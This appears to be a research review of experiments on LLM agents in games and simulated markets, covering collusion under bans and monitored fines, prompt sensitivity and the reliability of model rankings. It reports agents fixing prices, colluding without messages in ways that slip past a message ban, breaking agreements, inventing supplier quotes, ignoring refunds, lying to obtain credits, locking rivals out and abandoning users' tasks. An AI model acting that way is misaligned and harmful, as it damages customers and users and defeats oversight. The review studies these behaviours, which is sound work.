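If each firm maximizes its own profit given what the other makes, each produces about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices settle near $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and each earns $1,800. But either firm could then raise its profit to $2,000 by adding 20 units of its rival's product, which would cut the rival's profit to $1,200. Staying out of the rival's product is therefore the cooperative choice, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

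The market comes from an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 gradually began dividing the products, although their instructions did not mention collusion.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how far each firm specialises in one product and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive outcome. A firm that competes puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper product. Under the published thresholds, a share above roughly 84% is enough for a score of 4.

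### A ban with and without penalties

The experiment had three arms:

- In the first, the agents had no rule.
- In the second, every prompt contained a notice prohibiting collusion, market division and artificial limits on output. It warned that the firms' decisions "may be monitored", but nobody monitored them and violations had no consequences.
- In the third, a program checked each round's public figures for concentration, specialisation and quantities that moved together or stayed suspiciously similar. It began with a warning, went on to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), and could finally suspend a firm from the market. Firms that returned to a competitive pattern could regain good standing.

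In three pairs of firms, both firms ran on the same model, and in three they ran on different models. The table gives the average scores from 15 runs per pair in each arm.

| Firms' models | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
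| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| **Average** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement lowered the score for every pair. The ban lowered the average by only 0.08, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 Mini pairs divided the market more with the ban than without it, but that may also be chance, since scores typically varied by about one point between runs.

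Among the single-model pairs, Grok had the highest score without a rule and the lowest under both kinds of rule. The scores without a rule are too close to rank the three models reliably. But Grok scored 1.2 points below GPT-5 Mini under the ban, so the models seem to differ in how they respond to a written rule.

The wording of the ban may have weakened it. It prohibits "specialising on specific products" but also requires each firm to choose the quantities that maximise its own profit. Each firm makes one product more cheaply than the other, so an independent, profit-seeking firm would specialise to some extent. An agent that specialised could therefore conclude that it was competing normally.

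A rough calculation suggests why the fines worked better. Dividing the market earns each firm about $356 more per round than competing. The lowest fine is 35% of $1,800, or $630, so a firm that expects to be fined in more than 56% of rounds would earn more by competing. Like the contracts in *CoopEval*, the fines change which choice pays best, so they can work even if an agent disregards the rule itself.

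The threat of penalties alone did not make the agents comply. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs in the third arm, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first warning or penalty took effect around round five.

### Fines, feedback and the collusion score

The third arm differed from the second in more than its fines. Every round, each agent's prompt included whether it was in good standing and how many more clean rounds it needed to recover. Prompts for firms with a problem also included an instruction to "diversify across commodities". The ban contained general prohibitions and no feedback. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't test these personal notices without fines, so some of the improvement may come from repeated, specific instructions. They also tuned the fines in trial runs before the main experiment but don't describe a similar effort to improve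 the ban's wording.

The score has a more basic problem, because it measures how the firms split the market rather than what customers pay. Lin and colleagues found that their models often settled at about 80 units from one firm and 5 from the other. A run like that would score 4, even though 85 units bring the price down to $57.50, below the $63 customers would pay under competition.

The published score can also miss cases where the firms keep prices high. If each firm made 30 units of each product, the price would rise to $70, the same as when they divide the market perfectly, and each would earn $1,500. But the run would score 0, because neither firm would specialise in or dominate a product. The monitoring program might catch this pattern, since it also looks for quantities that stay too similar.

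The reported profits don't show whether the ungoverned firms gained from dividing the market. Without a rule, the two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run. Two competing firms would together earn about $2,889 a round, so they would reach that total in just under 28 rounds. One notice printed in the paper comes from round 25, so at least one run lasted that long. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than competing firms would have. The paper's measure of excess profit compares a whole run with a single competitive round, which makes the excess look enormous whatever the firms did.

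The experiment is therefore good evidence that monitoring and fines stop firms from splitting products among themselves, but much weaker evidence that these measures protect customers.

### Collusion without messages

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) measures collusion by profit. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make and set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. If they compete, they charge about 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round. If they act as a cartel, they charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and they earn 0.08 each.

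Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. In markets where every firm used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 firms captured 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite firms 72% and DeepSeek firms 24%. GPT-5 Nano firms captured none of it because their prices drifted above the cartel price, which drove customers away.

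Haiku also cooperated far more often than GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's games. In a market like Lee's, a readiness to cooperate with rivals keeps prices high, so Haiku's higher rate is not necessarily a point in its favour.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairing different models didn't reliably disrupt collusion. Lee found the same on average, but with large differences between combinations. Mixed markets tended to be more collusive than their models' single-model markets when they included Gemini, and less collusive when they included Claude. Two GPT firms were enough to stop prices from stabilizing in any four-firm market.

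Gemini also earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in the mixed markets, although it did the most to keep prices high. The others charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts. It acted roughly like an unconditional cooperator in a public goods game.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pricing game with three to eight Claude agents. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

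The result with a private channel is clear, but matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion. Sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price when they compete fiercely, so what matters is how far the price was above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. The profits Lee reports are stronger evidence that some models can keep prices up without exchanging messages. Banning private messages between pricing agents would therefore not be enough to prevent collusion.

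### A management that never intervenes

In the pricing games, the agents had nobody to report to. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, gave the agents in its Vending-Bench Arena a management contact. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a simulated vending machine on the same San Francisco street for a simulated year, aiming to make the most money. They knew their competitors were AI models, but human aliases hid which model was which.

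The models could complain about one another, but according to Inc. Russia, management never intervened. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, writes that management answered every complaint by saying it had received the report and might or might not act on it. A model could learn from a few such replies that breaking an agreement carried no official penalty.

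One episode shows how little this authority mattered. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, since all three paid $1.50. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus matched Sol's price, which was the only effective penalty Sol faced. Sol then complained to management about Opus and asked for a fine or disqualification, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

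TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, citing Andon Labs' July post, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 price-fixing agreements across all the runs, Sol two and Kimi one. These counts aren't adjusted for how many agreements each model made, and Opus may have had more to break because it proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six runs. Breaking a price-fixing agreement also usually lowers prices, so a customer might prefer a model that broke 11 to one that kept them all. As with the promises that Shi and colleagues studied, the number broken doesn't show who was harmed.

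Opus also invented quotes from competing suppliers to get better prices and deliberately ignored customers who were owed refunds. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. Knowing the rule didn't reliably stop Opus, and the written ban likewise failed to stop firms from dividing the market.

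The three models knew they were in a simulation, and Andon Labs regarded the results as individual observations more than a firm basis for ranking models. Its other tests in 2026 support that caution, because behaviour changed sharply from one model version to the next:

- In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier Claude models had.
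- Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.
- In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models in four games.

The September models didn't collude, but all three deceived their suppliers, so they weren't more honest in general. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments. A test for collusion alone would have missed this deception. The opponents also changed from test to test, so the absence of collusion in September may be due as much to that particular group of opponents as to Opus 5.5.

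### Chief executives and conflicting instructions

Anthropic also tested authority inside a team by giving groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. One prompt told them to form teams and work together, another specified the teams, and a third named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were bad with all of them.

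All the games were bad, so comparing their quality couldn't show much about the value of a chief executive. The chief executive also seems to have had no power beyond the instruction to obey. In the shared-resource game of Faulkner and colleagues, elected leaders helped even without fines, but they had special information about what everyone had taken.

The model version made a much clearer difference. In the largest groups, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly because their agents avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with substantial work on shared files. Opus 4.8 would look like a good collaborator if judged only by completed changes, even though its agents hardly collaborated.

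In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. There was no rule for which instruction took priority. With every model tested, the copies initially assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they interfered with one another's work.

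The conflict ended differently depending on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted the outcomes into truces, force (one agent locked the others out), passivity (all but one gave up) and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

The 98% for Mythos 5 includes some episodes in which one agent locked the others out and later reversed this, which Anthropic still counted as truces. Anthropic concludes that its more capable models weren't strictly better at resolving such conflicts, partly because they could use force sooner.

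A truce could also mean that some agents abandoned their instructions. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and let the fastest win, and the losers then gave up the task their users had set. In one case, the winner looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own version. In many other successful episodes, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to decide, which is probably what most users would want. The outcome shares count both kinds of truce together.

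### Claude, Grok and Gemini in mixed company

All the agents in Anthropic's experiments were Claude models. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days to see how a model's behaviour depends on the other models around it. Four towns used a single model each. The fifth had two Claude agents, three Gemini, three Grok and two GPT-5 Mini.

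Every town had written rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The rules appeared in a town constitution, the agents' instructions and the descriptions of the prohibited actions, but the software still let agents steal, punch and set fire to buildings. Penalties depended on the agents, who could pass sanctions or remove a member with 70% of the vote. Agents also had to earn energy to survive.

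The software did enforce some limits, whatever agents wrote or argued. For example, they could vote only at the town hall. Akkil and colleagues recommend this kind of limit for serious misuse, since an agent can't break a rule if the software blocks the action.

The table combines their results with the crime totals in *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a report by Emergence AI, which built the towns. The deception column counts only cases that the researchers could confirm against records such as account balances.

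| Model | Alive at the end (of 10) | Crimes in own town | Crimes per 100 actions, own town | Crimes per 100 actions, mixed town | Confirmed deceptions, own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Emergence AI ran each set-up several times but published figures from one run that it considered representative. It says the general pattern was the same in every run. It mostly used cheaper versions of the models to limit the cost of such long runs.

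Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but committed three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town, all by one of the two Claude agents there. Emergence AI presents this as evidence that a safe agent can learn bad habits from its neighbours. At the same rate, ten equally active Claude agents would have committed about 15 crimes in their own town, so the difference may be real. But one agent's behaviour in a single run can't show that it learned from others. It may have been retaliating, or it may have met situations that never arose in a town without thieves.

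Grok changed far more. Its agents committed 10 crimes in the mixed town, compared with about 105 if they had kept the crime rate from their own town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall to the influence of more law-abiding neighbours. Retaliation may also explain it. In a town of ten Grok agents, one attack could set off others, much as one defection can start a run of defections between two tit-for-tat players. Grok's high crime rate in its own town would then partly reflect the group, as Qwen's low contributions did in the single-model groups of Seyedin and colleagues.

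Agents running on the same model also differed widely. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count. Those two committed 7.8 and 3.1 crimes per 100 actions, and the third committed 0.6. The agents had different roles and relationships, which seem to have mattered more for Gemini than the change of town did.

The mixed town's total is uncertain because Emergence AI's own report gives a different total, 352 crimes, and neither publication explains the difference. Crime there rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but according to the company's report, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and those deaths would be enough to explain the change.

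Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Typically, an agent told others it was out of credits and would shut down unless they sent some, when it still had credits left. The researchers did not count 11 further cases in which Claude agents deceived others as part of declared experiments. The raw counts somewhat exaggerate how much more Claude's agents deceived, because all ten were active for the full 15 days. Grok's four cases came within about four days, which is nearly as many per day as Claude's. Gemini's town also lasted 15 days but had only five cases.

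In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed 12 deceptions, ten by Gemini agents and none by Claude agents. At the rate in the Claude-only town, the two Claude agents would have committed about four, so zero could be luck. Based on these small numbers, Claude agents committed slightly more crime in the mixed town than in their own and, if anything, deceived less.

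## The same game in different words

Presenting a game differently, without changing its rules, can change how a model plays it, though it shouldn't. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, one model's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 27%. Few studies check for such effects. If the effects differ between models, a ranking made with one prompt may not hold with another.

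### Same information, different layout

Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark, which appeared in August 2026, covers twelve open-weight models in 9,115 runs. All twelve models fit on one consumer graphics card, and most have 7 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They are much smaller than frontier models, so the results don't show how frontier models behave.

Each model played with copies of itself in five environments: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with punishment, a set of bargaining games, a game in which players try to undercut each other's request for money by exactly one, and a naming game in which 24 agents try to agree on a name.

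SILICA distinguishes two kinds of change to a prompt. The first presents the same information in a different form, for example by listing the actions in another order, setting out an agent's persona (a short description of its character) as a table instead of a sentence, or telling the history of the game as a story. The second changes the content, for example by giving agents a selfish persona, describing the actions in moral terms, shortening the agents' memory of past rounds, or asking them to reason step by step.

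Re-rendering significantly changed behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons with the same model's baseline, and new content did so in 56 of 111. The higher figure for new content isn't worrying in itself, since a model with a selfish persona ought to share less. Both figures leave out comparisons in which every run gave the same result, such as when a model always cooperated under both prompts. The share of all re-renderings that significantly changed behaviour is therefore below 11%.

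When changing a game's presentation did affect behavior, the effects could be very large. Reversing the order of the actions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation by 40 points. When the persona was put in a table, Phi-3 agents never agreed on a name, down from agreeing in 90% of runs, while Qwen2.5-7B agents contributed about 4 more of their 20 tokens to the public good.

Affonso shuffled the options every round, but that only averages the effect of their order. A model that cooperates 85% of the time with one order and 27% with the other would score about 56%, which is not its rate under either order.

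Some prompt changes that look like neutral choices of method can affect cooperation. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, as much as a selfish persona would. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had every model write out its reasoning, so their results may also depend on that request.

### Larger models and the layout of a persona

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in commercial models. They described the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, in a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. Two copies of a model then played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with each version. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 points less often with the list than with the paragraph. Changing the format shifted cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku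 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

GPT-5.2's earnings against a program that always cooperates suggest how the gap became so large. A player facing that program earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph, the largest possible difference, so it must have almost always defected with the table and almost always cooperated with the paragraph.

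Against a partner that never retaliates, GPT-5.2 earned 1.46 points less with the list than with the table, which implies that it defected in about 27% of rounds. The list therefore reduced cooperation by 27 percentage points with this partner, but by 76 between two copies of GPT-5.2, most likely because a few defections by one copy provoked the other to defect.

Other changes of format had little effect. Presenting the history of the game differently usually moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by less than 10 points. The layout of a persona matters much more, which would be hard to predict.

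### When the textbook answer stops paying

The models' training data probably includes descriptions of these games and their usual results, so a model could reproduce a famous finding from memory without using the payoffs in its prompt. Bin Tareaf tested for this by changing the payoffs so that the familiar result was no longer the profitable one.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of 100 points. If the responder accepts, they divide the points as proposed. If it refuses, neither gets anything. A responder that cares only about points should accept any positive offer, but people commonly refuse offers below about a third of the total.

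In the changed version, the responder gets a fixed 40 points for refusing, so it should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above. An offer of 37 can separate memory from calculation, because someone following the human habit would accept it, while someone following the payoffs would refuse it and get 3 more points. Offers of 20 and 45 can't, because both approaches lead to refusing 20 and accepting 45.

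At first, each model also made the offers, and seven of the nine never offered between 30 and 40 points. Bin Tareaf then gave the responders a fixed series of nine offers from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games for each.

R1-Distill, the only model in SILICA with reasoning training, switched from refusing to accepting at the right point. It refused offers up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two other models raised the highest offer they refused: Qwen3-14B from 25 to 33 and Qwen2.5-7B from 33 to 40. Bin Tareaf says both fell short. But a model that refuses an offer of 40 receives 40 anyway, so Qwen2.5-7B's limit may be as good as R1-Distill's, if the model applied it consistently.

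Most of the others did worse. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when refusing would have earned 40. Qwen2.5-14B lowered the minimum offer it would accept from 33 to 10, although refusing had become more valuable. Refusing every offer in the changed version would be correct for six of the nine offers, or 67%, but the median model scored 61%. The point at which a model starts accepting is therefore more informative than its overall score.

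Bin Tareaf's clearest example of a memorised limit is Qwen3-32B, which refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, close to where people start accepting. However, the same model showed no such limit in the standard game, where a memorised one should be most likely to appear. It may instead have compared the offers with 40 imprecisely, since accepting 33 and 37 lost it only 7 and 3 points.

The prisoner's dilemma gives better evidence of recall. When Bin Tareaf changed its payoffs so that cooperating was always the better choice, Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round is the textbook advice for the standard game, but here it only lost points. Three of ten models showed this pattern. The last-round defections that Affonso found in some frontier models could also come partly from recall, because recall and calculation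 lead to the same choice when the payoffs are standard.

Teo found a related pattern in public goods games with Qwen 2.5 models. The 32-billion-parameter version contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but it generally kept contributing in the last round even when the prompt marked it as final. The model seems to have associated a level of giving with a type of game, without accounting for what the final round implied.

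In Bin Tareaf's naming game, the order of a list also hid the negotiation that agents needed to agree on a name. When all agents saw the same ten names in the same order, agents in five models agreed on the first name from the very first interaction, which Bin Tareaf initially took for a convention retrieved from memory. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, groups of the same five models still settled on the same name, because the agents did share a preference for it. But they needed 75 to 129 interactions to form a convention, compared with 50 before, the fewest the test could detect.

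### Punishment that lowers contributions

Among people, the option to punish usually raises contributions. In SILICA's public goods game, agents could punish by paying one token to take three from another agent. This option instead lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that could be tested statistically, by up to 53% of the endowment, or nearly 11 of 20 tokens.

Agents bought punishment in a median 97% of runs, typically spending 2.5 tokens each per round. At that rate, an average agent also loses 7.5 tokens to other agents' punishments, so punishment uses up half its endowment. Across the 11 models, contributions fell furthest in those that spent most on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Bin Tareaf concludes that these agents respond to punishment the opposite way from people.

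The games with and without punishment differed by design, so adding the option does seem to have lowered contributions in those four models. The correlation is much weaker evidence that the punishments themselves lowered them, because nobody assigned the models different amounts of punishment. Contributions might instead have fallen for some other reason, giving agents more free-riding to punish. A third factor could also have caused both. For example, a model might treat the game as a contest once the prompt mentions taking tokens from others, and so punish heavily and stop giving.

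Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions didn't change when they had the option to punish. This fits Bin Tareaf's explanation, but the same result would appear if both models ignored most of what happened in the game. Without punishment, Qwen3-14B agents gave exactly half their tokens in the first and last rounds of every run, and Qwen3-8B agents gave everything. A better test would keep the prompt the same and have the software impose heavy fines in some games and light ones in others.

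Teo reports that Qwen 2.5 agents punished contributors, which would discourage giving if other agents responded to the punishment. Herrmann and colleagues found lower contributions in cities where this kind of punishment was more common.

### Payoff size and language

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which each tried to keep its penalties as low as possible. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and its partner received 10. The researchers then multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This should make no difference to a player who follows the payoffs because, like switching from dollars to cents, it leaves defecting as tempting as before.

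Cooperation still changed in all five models. Across the ten payoff sizes, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, GPT-5.4 Nano's from 44% to 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 37% to 45%. The largest changes came at the smaller payoff sizes, where some or all of the penalties were fractions. Grok's cooperation on the first move varied by 76 points, so much of the effect was present before either player had seen the other move. Shifts this large are unlikely to be due to chance, since repeating four of Gemini's conditions changed its rates by less than four points.

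The researchers also ran every game in five languages. The table gives cooperation rates in percent at the standard payoffs, except in the last column, which is for English with all penalties divided by 100. Each rate comes from 40 games. The bottom row, calculated from the published rates, shows how closely each column's ranking of the models matches the ranking in the first column.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Arabic | Chinese | English, penalties ÷ 100 |
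|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 88 | 80 | 99 | 84 | 54 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86 | 55 | 50 | 47 | 49 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74 | 78 | 81 | 83 | 70 | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 37 | 26 | 51 | 69 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 42 | 37 | 45 | 40 | 43 | 47 |
| **Rank correlation** | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The language that produces the most cooperation differs by model. On average across all payoff sizes, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated most in English, Claude in Chinese, Gemini in Arabic and Grok in Vietnamese. Qwen cooperated at nearly the same rate in English, Chinese and Vietnamese.

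The order may have been reshuffled in Chinese because of how the models handle a contradictory instruction, rather than because of the language. The Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties but ask the agent to maximise its reward. The French and Vietnamese prompts don't have this flaw, and the order with them stayed close to the English one. The last column doesn't have this problem either, because only the size of the numbers changed.

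The word "cooperative" also caused confusion. Half of the agents were told "You are cooperative" in their prompt and the other half "You are selfish". Qwen agents cooperated 7% of the time with the first line and 80% with the second, and Grok agents also cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. The prompt's story involves partners in crime, and Huynh and colleagues suggest that the two models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators. Qwen's overall rate of about 44% averages two nearly opposite behaviours, so it doesn't show how Qwen acted under either prompt.

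### Rankings made with one prompt

A change of prompt can reorder models only if it affects them differently. Suppose each model's cooperation rate is the sum of four parts: an overall average, an amount for the model, an amount for the prompt, and an amount for that model with that prompt. Statisticians call the last part an interaction. The difference between models A and B under one prompt is then

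(model A − model B) + (interaction A − interaction B)

When two models are compared on the same prompt, the overall average and the prompt's general effect cancel out. A prompt that adds 10 points to every model's score doesn't change their order. But if A leads B by 20 points on average, and a particular prompt raises B's score by 15 and lowers A's by 15, B leads by 10 on that prompt.

In the data of Huynh and colleagues, language by itself accounts for only 1.5% of the variance, while the interaction between model and language accounts for 17.0%. GPT cooperates more in English and Claude more in Chinese, so the differences largely cancel out in an average over models. Similarly, Teo found that describing the game in competitive terms had no overall effect on first-round contributions, because larger models gave less under that description and smaller ones didn't.

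In the study by Huynh and colleagues, average differences between the models account for 45.4% of the variance, the interaction between model and payoff size for 17.9%, and the interaction between model and language for 17.0%. A further 8.7% is left over and includes chance. Together these make up all the variation between models given the same prompt, which is 89.0% of the total. Only about half of that variation (45.4 out of 89.0) reflects differences that persist on average across prompts. The share would be different for other models, particularly since Grok changed much more than the rest.

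Ye and colleagues' results raise the same problem. If GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 points more often with one persona format than with another, it must have cooperated at least 76% of the time with the first and at most 24% with the second. Any model that stayed between 24% and 76% with both formats would rank below GPT-5.2 with the first and above it with the second.

Adding a manager or a penalty to a game also adds sentences to the prompt, so a model may respond to the wording as well as the incentive. Researchers could separate the two effects by describing the same manager or penalty in different words, or by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the size of the penalty.

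Testing several prompts can also show which differences between models are dependable. Huynh and colleagues tested 50 combinations of language and payoff size, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more than Qwen3 235B in every one. The ranking of Gemini and Grok was far less consistent. In English alone, Grok cooperated less than Gemini at the four smallest payoff sizes and more at the other six.

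## Testing whether a baseline predicts

A change of prompt can reorder models by itself, so a disagreement between two published rankings doesn't show that an institution caused it. The most suitable data come from Seyedin and colleagues, who tested the same six models in groups that could talk and groups that could not. When the models are ranked by average contribution, their order in the silent groups has a rank correlation of 0.43 with their order in the groups that could talk. But they ran the silent condition twice, and the rankings from those two runs have a rank correlation of only 0.66.

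### What the test needs

To test whether a baseline predicts behavior under an institution, a researcher should run the same model versions in the same game with and without that institution. The payoffs, number of rounds, opponents, measure and wording should match, apart from the sentences that describe the institution. The measure also needs room to vary in both conditions.

Each condition needs repeated runs, and the baseline needs at least two separate sets of runs. Suppose a model drops from second place to fifth when researchers add a penalty. If it also drops to fifth when they rerun the baseline, the penalty may not have caused the drop.

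The researcher should then compare how the models rank as well as their averages. In Seyedin and colleagues' data, letting agents talk raised the average contribution across the six models from 5.9 tokens to 14.7, and every model gave at least slightly more. Those averages don't show which models overtook others.

A study that found a correlation of 0.43 would also need about 16 models to bring the chance of a random order doing as well below 5%. Affonso tested 25 models, which would be enough, but did not run the games both with and without an institution.

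### A worked example

The table ranks the six models by average contribution, out of 20 tokens, with no messages and with both public and private messages. Neither condition had a manager. The last column is the squared difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | No messages | Rank | Public and private | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.0 | 1 | 19.9 | 1 | 0 |
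| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 2 | 10.0 | 5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 3 | 15.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini | 5.6 | 4 | 18.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok | 0.4 | 5 | 19.0 | 2 | 9 |
| Qwen | 0.0 | 6 | 5.68 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 20. When there are no ties, the rank correlation for n models is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

With six models, the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210, so the correlation is 1 − 120/210 = 0.43.

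Six models can be put in 720 orders, and 151 of those orders would give a correlation of 0.43 or more. A random order would do at least this well 21% of the time. The correlation would have to be at least 0.83 for that chance to fall below 5%.

The correlation also depends heavily on one model. Qwen came last both times, and the correlation among the other five is exactly 0. Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek were within 0.3 tokens of one another in the silent groups, and treating them as tied lowers the correlation across all six models to 0.27.

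Ranking the models by cooperation rate instead gives about 0.88, which is unlikely to arise by chance. GPT-4o accounts for much of the difference. It almost always gave something, so its cooperation rate stayed at the top, but it kept giving about 10 tokens while Claude, Gemini and Grok rose to 18 or more. In this experiment, the baseline predicted fairly well which models would contribute something, but poorly which would contribute the most.

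### The same condition twice

Seyedin and colleagues ran silent groups without a manager twice, once as their main baseline and once in the speech experiment. Each cell gives the cooperation rate and the average contribution.

| Model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100%, 10.0 | 100%, 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7%, 9.95 | 99.5%, 9.95 |
| Gemini | 96%, 12.0 | 55.5%, 5.6 |
| DeepSeek | 64%, 8.44 | 97%, 9.7 |
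| Grok | 16%, 1.52 | 4.5%, 0.4 |
| Qwen | 0%, 0.0 | 0%, 0.0 |

Ranked by contribution, Gemini fell from first place to fourth, and Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek each moved up one. The squared rank differences sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so the rank correlation is 1 − 72/210 = 0.66. A random order would give a correlation at least this high about 9% of the time, so it doesn't reliably differ from zero either.

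The rank correlation between the two sets of cooperation rates is 0.94, because only Gemini and DeepSeek swapped places. But Gemini's rate fell by 40 points. A rank correlation depends only on the models' order, not on how much their scores change, so a high value doesn't mean the scores are repeatable.

Small samples probably explain much of the instability. All the rates in the second set are multiples of half a percentage point, which is what two games of 100 decisions each would produce. The agents in a game respond to one another, so a whole group may settle into giving or not giving. If so, 200 decisions are little more than two independent observations. One Gemini game in which nearly everyone gave and another in which hardly anyone did could average about 55%. Seyedin and colleagues don't report results for individual games, so this explanation is a guess.

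Poor repeatability limits what any baseline can predict. A standard formula for the effect of measurement noise is

expected correlation = true correlation × √(repeatability of first ranking × repeatability of second ranking)

Even if the true rankings with and without speech were identical, the expected correlation between the measured rankings would be only 0.66 if each had a repeatability of 0.66. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.43 for this gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.65, or about 0.53 if the ranking with speech was perfectly repeatable. These estimates are rough because the 0.66 comes from only six models.

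Some of the other comparisons look odd for the same reason. The second silent set agrees better with the groups that had only private messages (0.71) than with the first silent set (0.66), but this doesn't show that private messages disturb the ranking less than keeping the groups silent does.

The choice of baseline run can change the sign of the correlation. For the condition in which elected managers paid 3 tokens a round to do the job, the published contributions cover every model except Qwen. The order of these models has a correlation of 0.3 with their order in the first silent set and −0.6 with their order in the second. If Qwen had also come last in this condition, the correlations would be 0.6 and 0.09.

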